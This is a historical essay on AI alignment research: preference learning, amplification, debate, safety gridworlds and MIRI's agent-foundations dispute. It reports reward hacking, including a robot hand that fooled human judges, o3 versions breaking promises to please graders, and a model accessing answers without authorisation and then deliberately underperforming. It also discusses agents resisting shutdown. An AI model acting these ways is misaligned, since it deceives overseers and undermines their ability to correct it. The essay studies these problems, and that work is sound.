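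With this weighting, a person can expect AGI to be distant and still have reason to work on the early case. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and that an hour of work is worth 10 if it does and 1 otherwise. The early case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the hour's expected value and the later case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71% of the value comes from a scenario the person considers unlikely.

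Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that nobody could align a prosaic AGI and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is hard to be confident that a problem is insoluble, because that requires ruling out every possible approach. If the problem was insoluble, he wanted to establish that early, since strong evidence might persuade AI researchers to change course or coordinate. His argument gives a good reason to attempt the problem but does not show that the attempt will succeed.

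### Learning from human comparisons

Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI (interview with Filan, 2021). In June 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which described a method for training an agent with a reward that a neural network learned from people's choices, instead of one written by programmers.

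A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them. A second network, the *reward model*, gives a predicted reward to every moment of a clip. Adding these up gives a total *a* for clip A and a total *b* for clip B, and the method turns the totals into a prediction about the person's choice:

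probability of preferring A = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Here exp(*a*) is the constant 2.718 raised to the power *a*. If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer. The chess rating system similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

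Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. The error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, this is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Choosing B therefore leads to a larger correction, which lowers the predicted reward for behaviour like that in A and raises it for behaviour like that in B. To allow for careless answers, the full method assumes that people choose at random 10% of the time, which reduces the predicted probability of A from 73% to about 71%.

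The agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward. As its behaviour changes, people compare new clips, and their comparisons improve the reward model. The system trains several reward models and shows people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. Choosing pairs this way saved effort on some tasks but made results worse on others.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The robot meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. On eight standard robotics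 tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the real reward.

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper and hid the scores from the agent. People compared 5,500 pairs of clips for each game. In separate runs, a computer chose the clip with the higher real score from each pair, which gave a benchmark free of human error.

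| Game | Result compared with training on the real score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 computer-made comparisons |
| Seaquest | Slower to learn, but eventually close with computer-made comparisons |
| Qbert | Eventually close with computer-made comparisons, but failed to beat the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Substantial improvement, but never equal with computer-made comparisons |
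| Enduro | Better with human comparisons |

Human judgement helped in Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. An agent that makes random moves seldom passes one, so it could learn little from the score. On most of the other games, human comparisons did about as well as computer-generated ones or slightly worse.

The method was also cheap. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Researchers had trained agents from human preferences since at least 2011, but on much simpler tasks. The new work showed that the idea could scale to deep learning.

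Research on training agents from human preferences produced two clear examples of reward hacking. In some runs, a computer made all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model could not adjust to what the agent learned later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to grasp it, and the people judging the clips approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines that helped people judge depth.

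### Amplification and debate

The robot hand showed that preference training can be no better than the judgement of the people who compare the clips. Nobody can tell from a short clip whether an economic policy is wise or a large computer network is secure. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed two ways to help people judge such work.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method that breaks hard questions into easier ones. A person receives a question, passes smaller questions to several copies of an AI system, and combines their answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first it answers at random, so the person does all the work and the system learns only the simplest answers. Once it can give those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder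 questions, and the system learns from these too. If every round works, the system eventually approximates a very large team of people working together.

AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, but the rules of Go gave it an outside check on who had won. Amplification's only standard is how the person divides up questions and combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the process on five artificial problems. In one, the system had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times. A question about 64 shuffles can be split into two questions about 32. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program divided the questions in place of a person,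 and the researchers had chosen problems that it could divide perfectly. The experiment showed that the training process could be stable, but left open whether people can divide real problems.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue before a human judge. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other left out. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

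A mathematical version shows how much a weak judge could gain. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also give the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the disputed range until, after about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

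In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who checks a single answer can settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. The same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably much larger. Irving and colleagues stressed that this was only an analogy, because real systems do not play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

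In their experiment, two debaters argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, which was a simple program. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not invent one, so this was easier than a debate in words. Language systems were not yet good enough to debate in words, which is a partial exception to Christiano's view that researchers would learn little by waiting. Theoretical work on debate has continued, most recently in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

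A year after its joint work with OpenAI, DeepMind also adopted preference training as a long-term plan. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research programme based on learning rewards from people.

### DeepMind's gridworlds

Machine learning researchers often compare methods on a shared test, as they had done with ImageNet. Safety research had no such collection of tests until *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine small simulated worlds, each a grid of at most ten squares by ten. Each world has a reward that the agent can see and a hidden *performance function* that measures what the designers want. In five of the worlds the two differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while behaving badly.

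"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) includes a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction, while a hidden performance score counts the laps it completes. The agent can earn just as many points by moving back and forth over the same arrow. In another world, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each one that looks watered. It can also earn this reward by putting a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered.

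A third environment tests whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. The agent can reach its goal by a long route or take a shortcut, but it loses 30 points for the shortcut if the supervisor is present. The supervisor is there half the time, and the agent can always tell. Leike and colleagues developed this test with researchers at MIRI and compared the problem to diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

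Two leading reinforcement learning systems of the time, A2C and Rainbow, failed all three tests. They went back and forth in the boat race, used the bucket, and took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. They also did badly when the researchers moved the bridge over a lake of lava by one square, and sometimes ran straight into the lava.

Leike and colleagues expected the failures, since neither system could learn about the hidden performance function. They defended judging an agent by a standard it cannot see on the grounds that the rewards designers write for real systems often leave out part of what they want. The gridworlds turned arguments about misbehaviour into tests that anyone could download and run, though Leike and colleagues noted that such tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that a system is safe.

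### Why the research moved

Shorter timelines were one cause of the move to machine learning, but they do not explain why researchers chose that direction. In 2013 Muehlhauser had said that if he expected AGI by about 2025, he would spend nearly everything on mathematics. Christiano's argument combines short timelines with the belief that an early AGI would probably resemble existing learning systems, which together give a reason to study those systems. *Concrete Problems* relied on neither belief. It justified safety research by pointing out that learning systems were acting in more complex settings and with less supervision, which was true whatever one thought about AGI.

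Another cause was that researchers now had suitable systems to experiment on. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents on games that DeepMind had made into a standard test, and used freely available software to run the games. Leike and colleagues tested two existing agents in new environments. Nobody could have run these experiments with comparable systems in 2012, because no learning agent could yet play a range of Atari games from the screen alone.

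More money and jobs helped safety research grow. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), organisations explicitly working on the risk from superintelligent machines spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had programmes on this risk. Companies spent about $1.6 million of the 2016 total. These are rough estimates, partly because they assume that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year. Several important researchers had moved from nonprofits to DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries were higher, so spending probably grew faster than the amount of research.

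AI safety still had very few researchers at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows, and DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. MIRI still had the largest coherent research programme, and AI Impacts recommended training more senior researchers to take up the *Concrete Problems* agenda. The machine learning approach had therefore become prominent before many people worked on it. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $10 million a year to OpenAI, more than the whole field's estimated spending in 2016, although the grant also supported OpenAI's other work.

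Academic respectability made it easier for people to take these jobs. The Puerto Rico conference had made AI risk an acceptable topic, and *Concrete Problems* gave researchers a way to work on it without endorsing predictions about superintelligence. Its acknowledgements list detailed comments from prominent figures such as Peter Norvig, Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind's Shane Legg. The preference paper appeared at one of the field's main conferences, so safety work could now count towards an ordinary research career.

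The order of events suggests that usable learning systems and a respectable way of describing the problems mattered most at first. *Concrete Problems* appeared before the largest grants and almost a year before MIRI revised its timelines, so neither can have started the shift. Some earlier funding did help, as a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's part in the paper. Later, shorter timelines gave funders and researchers a reason to favour the new approach, and larger budgets let them hire for it.

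### Weak systems and strong ones

All of these experiments used systems far weaker than people, and a method that works on them may fail on an AGI. In MIRI's machine-learning agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) required solutions to work on systems "much more capable" than any that existed. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system did not know some discoverable fact or could not devise a certain strategy. This objection applies to OpenAI's white lines, which solved the problem with the robot hand, because a more capable system might have found a deception that the lines did not reveal.

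Leike and colleagues made the modest claim that a method that fails on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to be safe in the real world, so simple tests can rule out bad ideas even if they cannot confirm good ones. Christiano's proposals, amplification and debate, were more ambitious. They were meant to strengthen supervision as the systems improved, because the human supervisor would use the same systems to help with judging.

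Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. He thought Christiano tended to assume that training a system for some behaviour produces exactly that behaviour. Yudkowsky expected the system to mostly conform but deviate in many odd ways, and thought that combining large numbers of such systems could make the deviations worse. Christiano could reply that each system would learn under the supervision of a slightly weaker one that was already aligned. That makes each step smaller, but errors could still either shrink or accumulate over many steps. The 2018 amplification experiment could not settle which would happen, because its program divided every question correctly. This disagreement became part of the wider dispute over whether safety needed a theory first.

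### Models that learn to please their grader

Preference training soon moved from games to language models and has since become a standard part of making chatbots. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained without them. But the people comparing the summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length.

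Developers now also train models on huge numbers of tasks scored by automatic graders, and reward hacking has become a practical problem. The cleaning robot's designer had chosen the wrong reward. More subtly, a model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, this model behaves exactly like one that shares its developers' aims, so more training of the same kind may not correct it.

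Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), working at OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of a version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training because the model might have disbelieved the claims or suspected a test if they had put them in the prompt. A large difference between the copies' behaviour would show that it depended on what the model believed about the grader.

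In one test, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided with the grader against users or developers more often, although the strength of the trend varied by task. Behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, and not just more likely to believe the documents.

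These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures do not show how the released o3 behaved. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would reliably fix the problem, because a model might learn only that graders reward good behaviour in certain situations. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards what it believed the grader wanted, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

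Research from 2025 found that training a model to exploit its reward can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that such exploits are acceptable reduces this effect but does not remove it. Anthropic also reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

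## The dispute over whether foundational theory could be ready in time

While researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran experiments on learning systems, MIRI's main programme was still agent foundations, the mathematics of an ideal agent. From 2016 MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Christiano argued about its value, often in public. Critics doubted that anyone could finish the theory before AGI arrived, that it would apply to systems built by machine learning, and that a safe AI needed it at all. These doubts are independent, and an earlier date for AGI does not affect them all in the same way.

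### The problems MIRI wanted to solve

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess position never dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a branching tree of moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to say what their shortcuts should approximate. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess, stating exactly what problem an intelligent agent has to solve and leaving practical designs until later.

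They did not think testing alone could make a powerful system safe. One of their examples was an evolutionary program that was set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts the designers considered relevant would not have shown this. A machine more intelligent than its designers could find far stranger solutions, and some might be catastrophic.

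Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on immediately, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that nobody could safely hand over to an early AI.

*Decision theory* is the study of which action is best. The usual method is to work out what would happen after each available action and pick the one with the best result. But a computer program will take only one action, so to evaluate the others it has to consider worlds in which its own code does something it does not do. Suppose it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. To use invented scores, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Under standard causal reasoning, each program treats the copy's choice as fixed, so defecting always gains a point. Both therefore defect and get 1. But the copies must choose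 alike, so each would have got 2 by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a rule that handles such cases, including harder ones in which the other player makes the same choice only 98% of the time. They cited a promising result from 2014, in which programs that could read each other's code cooperated without letting others exploit them.

*Logical uncertainty* is doubt about the consequences of things one already knows. For example, a box might contain a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can express doubt about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner may know exactly how the machine is built and still lack the time to work out the answer. The same is true of anyone judging a complicated plan or piece of software.

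Soares and Fallenstein called the problem of trusting a successor *Vingean reflection*, after Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor cannot check everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no more intelligent. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. It would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's must be too because the successor reasons the same way. But results in logic going back to Kurt Gödel show that a formal system that can prove its own soundness in this way is inconsistent.

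*Corrigibility* means accepting correction. An agent with a goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since it would no longer pursue the original goal after the change. MIRI studied a small version of this problem in which the agent has a shutdown button. An agent that would rather keep running will prevent people from pressing the button, and one that would rather shut down will get it pressed. Soares and Fallenstein wanted preferences that lead to neither. They did not expect a penalty for deception to be enough, because the agent could look for deceptions that the penalty's definition of deception failed to cover.

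The agenda also covered how an agent can model a world it is part of, which MIRI called naturalised induction, and how an agent could learn what people value.

### The market behind logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues sought a rule for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and for improving those probabilities as proofs arrive.

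"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. Each day, a theorem-proving program adds to a list of proven statements, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders, which are also computer programs, buy and sell at those prices.

Suppose each statement says that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, and there is no quick way to predict these digits. About one statement in ten should be true. If the reasoner keeps charging 6 cents a share, a trader can buy 100 shares for $6, collect about $10 once the proofs arrive, and do the same with the next 100. The trader profits without calculating any digits because the reasoner has missed a simple pattern, and it can keep profiting until the price approaches 10 cents.

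*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same result, gives the general definition of a *logical inductor* as a computable reasoning process whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its problem. It exploits the prices if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

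Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to construct a logical inductor for any theorem-proving program. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The construction merges the trades from a list of all traders into one "supertrader", adding more traders each day, and sets prices that keep the supertrader from profiting. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader could too, so none can.

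This one condition also implies that, in the long run, the inductor's probabilities become consistent with one another and well calibrated, and that it forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. In a public Q&A that October, MIRI (2016) also pointed to a result about self-trust. A logical inductor believes, roughly, that if its future self is confident of a statement, the statement is probably true. Adopting the stronger principle that whatever its future self proves is true would make it inconsistent. Replacing proof with high probability therefore avoided part of the problem of trusting a successor.

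Logical induction was still a long way from a usable system. The theorem is about the long run and gives no guarantee about how good the prices will be on any given day. The traders have to be efficient but the inductor does not, and calculating its prices takes far too much computing for practical use. A logical inductor also has beliefs but no goals, and it takes no actions. Soares told the session that logical induction was "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level" and called it one step on a path. But he counted it as serious progress on two, perhaps three, of the five large open problems he had named a year earlier. He had said that he would lose confidence in MIRI's approach if it produced nothing of this calibre within five years.

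### Whether MIRI could finish in time

Logical induction was still unpublished when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy's advisers Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei divided four of them among themselves, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. The four advisers then spent a day discussing the research with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation.

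The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The main exception was a paper in which a proof-checking system reasoned about itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Some advisers thought that solving the agenda's problems might be useful but that progress would be difficult.

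The poor reviews are the best outside evidence for the worry that the theory would come too late, but they have weaknesses. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to judge whether further hires would be useful and partly to avoid reviewing Christiano's collaborations with MIRI. MIRI had also predicted that, even if it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress, but MIRI also had no quick way to demonstrate progress to a funder.

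Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 partly because it was unsure of its own verdict on the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge it, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI for describing the alignment problem in detail when almost nobody else did. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. Before Open Philanthropy made a larger grant in 2017, an outside researcher praised MIRI's result on logical induction.

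In March 2017 Soares predicted how much progress MIRI's public research would make that year, and MIRI published his figures beside those for the two previous years. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The research areas include error tolerance, which includes corrigibility, and value specification, the study of how to give an agent the right goals.

| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 achieved | 2016 predicted | 2016 achieved | 2017 predicted |
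|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Half of the ten earlier predictions were exactly right. Progress exceeded the prediction only in logical uncertainty in 2015 and Vingean reflection in 2016. It fell short on error tolerance in both years and on value specification in 2016. By its own account, MIRI was doing better on how an agent should reason than on how to give an agent good goals or correct its mistakes. Adding the machine-learning agenda would not change this, because MIRI already counted most of that work under the two weakest areas.

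The ratings don't measure how much of the theory remained, because no score stands for a finished theory. Two years of sizable progress could still leave most of a problem unsolved. MIRI was also grading its own work, and each score depends on the largest single result in an area, so ten modest results count the same as one. The figures for 2017 are low partly because Soares planned to have his researchers spend more of their time on a newer programme of unpublished research, which MIRI gave up in 2020.

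### Whether it would apply to learned systems

Even a finished theory might not describe the AI that companies built. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought this especially likely if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and explained his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (July 2017). He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some mistakes in an advanced AI's design would be catastrophic, and that people should worry if they could not describe what such a system was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide that description.

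Dewey's main evidence was that he could find no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a model of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him AIXI had inspired them, but he considered this much less than MIRI was hoping for. He also thought practical systems might only be able to approximate MIRI's theory, and that the approximations might lose the properties that made it attractive. In principle, someone might describe a neural network as a rough version of an ideal reasoner and still learn nothing about how the network could fail.

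Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. Bayes' rule helps researchers justify and understand machine learning methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. Another commenter drew a comparison with software engineering, where programs in which several processes change the same data at once are notoriously hard to get right. Engineers use a special logic to state how those processes should behave. The logic covers only part of the program, but it makes that error-prone part easier to design and check.

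These replies defend a more modest use of the theory than the one MIRI had in mind in 2013, when Yudkowsky said that a project would have to build on it from the start. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (Rice, 2020) distinguishes the two. The modest view is that researchers who are less confused about reasoning and goals will be better at predicting and fixing faults in whatever AI people build. The success of deep learning does much more damage to the ambitious view, which requires a theory precise enough to build an agent from.

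Dewey put the chance that the theory would apply at perhaps 25%. He lowered this to about 20% because few AI researchers had become strong advocates of it, even among those he considered thoughtful about the risks. In the 2016 question-and-answer session, a participant from MIRI had predicted that logical induction would appeal mainly to researchers who already found theories like AIXI useful.

The lack of advocates is weaker evidence than it seems, as Dewey partly acknowledged. He believed MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, but few professional philosophers had taken that up either, which he attributed to social factors and poor communication. He did not think this explained AI researchers' lack of support, because his advisers knew the work well and were still unconvinced. Wei Dai noted that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning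 or favoured alignment methods based on it, and so might share a blind spot. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and probably knew it as well as anyone outside the institute.

### Whether a safe AI needed the theory

Dewey's remaining concern was that other research might make the theory unnecessary. He thought there was about a 75% chance that training AI to reason in ways people approve of was more promising, an idea he took largely from Christiano's work on prosaic alignment. The system would not have to copy human judgement perfectly. Christiano had argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they do not want to be killed or manipulated. A system that is roughly right will ask its users what to do, and their answers will help correct its remaining errors. Dewey also expected weaker systems to fail first, in ways that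 would show researchers whether they needed a deeper theory.

With this alternative in mind, Dewey lowered his estimate from 20% to about 10%. This was the probability that the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity, so it did not account for doubt about whether MIRI could finish. If, for illustration, the theory had a 30% chance of maturing in time, the overall probability of significant help would be 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. Dewey still wanted someone to pursue the theory, because few other funders would pay for the work and because he respected MIRI's judgement. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

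Christiano argued that many of the difficulties people raised about his approach would eventually affect MIRI's too. For instance, a logical inductor can be unreliable in much the same ways as a trained network, and both approaches have to break thinking down into smaller steps. He therefore wanted researchers to concentrate more on these shared difficulties and less on decision theory or self-reference. Elsewhere he put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50", and described MIRI's view on whether it could work as "obviously not". He thought the field should try the easy approaches thoroughly before rallying behind a very hard one.

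MIRI disputed that Christiano's approach was the easy one. Wei Dai added that it might look more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. He also asked how an AI limited to reasoning that people approve of could compete with one that used any reasoning that worked.

Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, had set out the case for the theory earlier in 2017. She distinguished the parts of an AI system that its designers understand from the reasoning that develops inside it. In AlphaGo, the designers understand the tree search and the training procedure, but not what the policy network does when it suggests a move. Her account of MIRI's worry has five steps:

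1. The first AI systems able to change the course of history will be good at working out the consequences of actions and planning accordingly.
2. If the field carries on as usual, this ability will not be in the parts that designers understand.
3. It will therefore develop in the parts they do not understand.
4. Planning that develops there will probably come with a more or less random goal.
5. The first such systems will therefore have goals that conflict with human interests, and the result will be a catastrophe.

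MIRI hoped to avoid the second step by finding the principles of good reasoning and persuading developers to build on them. Taylor acknowledged that designers would still have to give the system the right goal. She thought MIRI's focus on problems such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for. She also observed that AlphaGo's search already handled a form of logical uncertainty by estimating the results of calculations too long to carry out, and that its designers had built it without a general theory.

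Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to her account, was most sceptical of the first step. He thought the first decisive systems might plan well only within limited domains, as AlphaGo plans moves without modelling the physical world. He was also unsure about the fourth step, because training might push a system's goals towards something reasonable.

Soares thought developers could build a very capable AI without understanding good reasoning, and said he would be less worried if they needed that understanding. He was concerned that they could succeed without it and end up with a system that was much harder to align. The success of deep learning is therefore consistent with his view, but it weakens the research-first strategy, because developers who can reach AGI without the theory have little reason to wait for it.

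Soares answered Dewey with an example from the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. The decision seemed small, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later. He thought many seemingly small mistakes early in the design of an AGI could similarly make it very hard to align, and that designers without a good theory would have to rely more on guesswork and trial and error. He did not expect the AGI to be free of bugs or proven safe.

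In October 2018, Yudkowsky answered the complaint that MIRI's problems were unrealistic with a fictional dialogue about people building rockets without a theory of gravity or orbits. A mathematician is trying to work out how fast to fire a cannonball so that it would circle the Earth forever. A sceptic objects that nobody plans to travel to the Moon by cannonball and that engineers can deal with steering once they have a real rocket. The mathematician replies that nobody can yet say where to point a rocket to reach the Moon, even in an idealised world without air or weather. She is studying the cannonball to become less confused, and she would not trust anyone's plan for a real rocket until they could solve the simple case.

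The dialogue is a good answer to people who dismissed logical induction because no one could run it. But it assumes that intelligence, like the motion of planets, follows a few simple laws that people can find by studying idealised cases. Dewey's search for examples in AI tested that assumption and had found none.

### Short timelines as an argument for theory

MIRI's supporters could accept that AGI might come soon and conclude that foundational theory was more urgent. Soares and Fallenstein believed that building an aligned AI required more theoretical knowledge than building a misaligned one. If they were right, an earlier AGI would leave fewer years to acquire that knowledge. MIRI wrote in 2017 that alignment might need a major research effort lasting several years, starting soon, and that such an effort might come close to being enough. Soares also thought that a careful AGI team was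 less likely to cause a catastrophe by accident than to get stuck, able to see that its system was misaligned but unable to fix it in a reasonable time. Theory done in advance would give such a team a head start.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the theory takes to develop. Suppose it takes 15 years. If AGI is 40 years away, researchers can wait five years and still finish in time. If AGI is 18 years away, the same delay makes them late, so the work is urgent. If AGI is eight years away, they will be late even if they start today. MIRI acknowledged that progress in basic research is hard to predict, so nobody could say with much confidence which of these cases applied.

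Soares expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many possible failures at once, so the work might be useful before every problem was solved. The LessWrong commenter, by contrast, argued in 2013 that abstract work on a provably safe design was useless until it was complete. A partial theory is more useful for understanding other people's systems than for building a safe one from scratch.

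Short timelines also make it less likely that the theory will apply, because an AGI built soon would probably resemble existing learning systems. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion to Soares and Fallenstein about where to work. In the 2016 question-and-answer session, she argued, much as Christiano did, that work on early AGI was more valuable because the field would have done less safety research by then, and that this was a reason to study machine learning. Her colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen told questioners that he would probably do something different if the research was moving too slowly, AGI seemed close enough, and steering universities and companies towards alignment looked too difficult.

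### Agent foundations since 2018

Garrabrant and Abram Demski later reorganised MIRI's problems under the name "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The work continued at MIRI until 2024, when the institute parted ways with its agent foundations team, whose members carried on independently. According to MIRI's newsletter that June, Soares and Yudkowsky, the programme's founders, had become less optimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in the time available, and they gave the rapid progress of AI as the reason.

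A small number of researchers still pursue the theory. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later moved into agent foundations, defended it in a retrospective on LessWrong in August 2026. He called it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. He thought Open Philanthropy had judged MIRI by the taste of AI researchers who did not yet take the risk seriously, and that it should have counted MIRI's early warnings strongly in MIRI's favour. MIRI's foresight is some evidence of good judgement, but it does not show that MIRI's mathematics would work. Ngo also reported that a logic professor had recently said the result in a 2013 paper on truth and probability, which Christiano wrote with MIRI researchers, belongs in every logic textbook.

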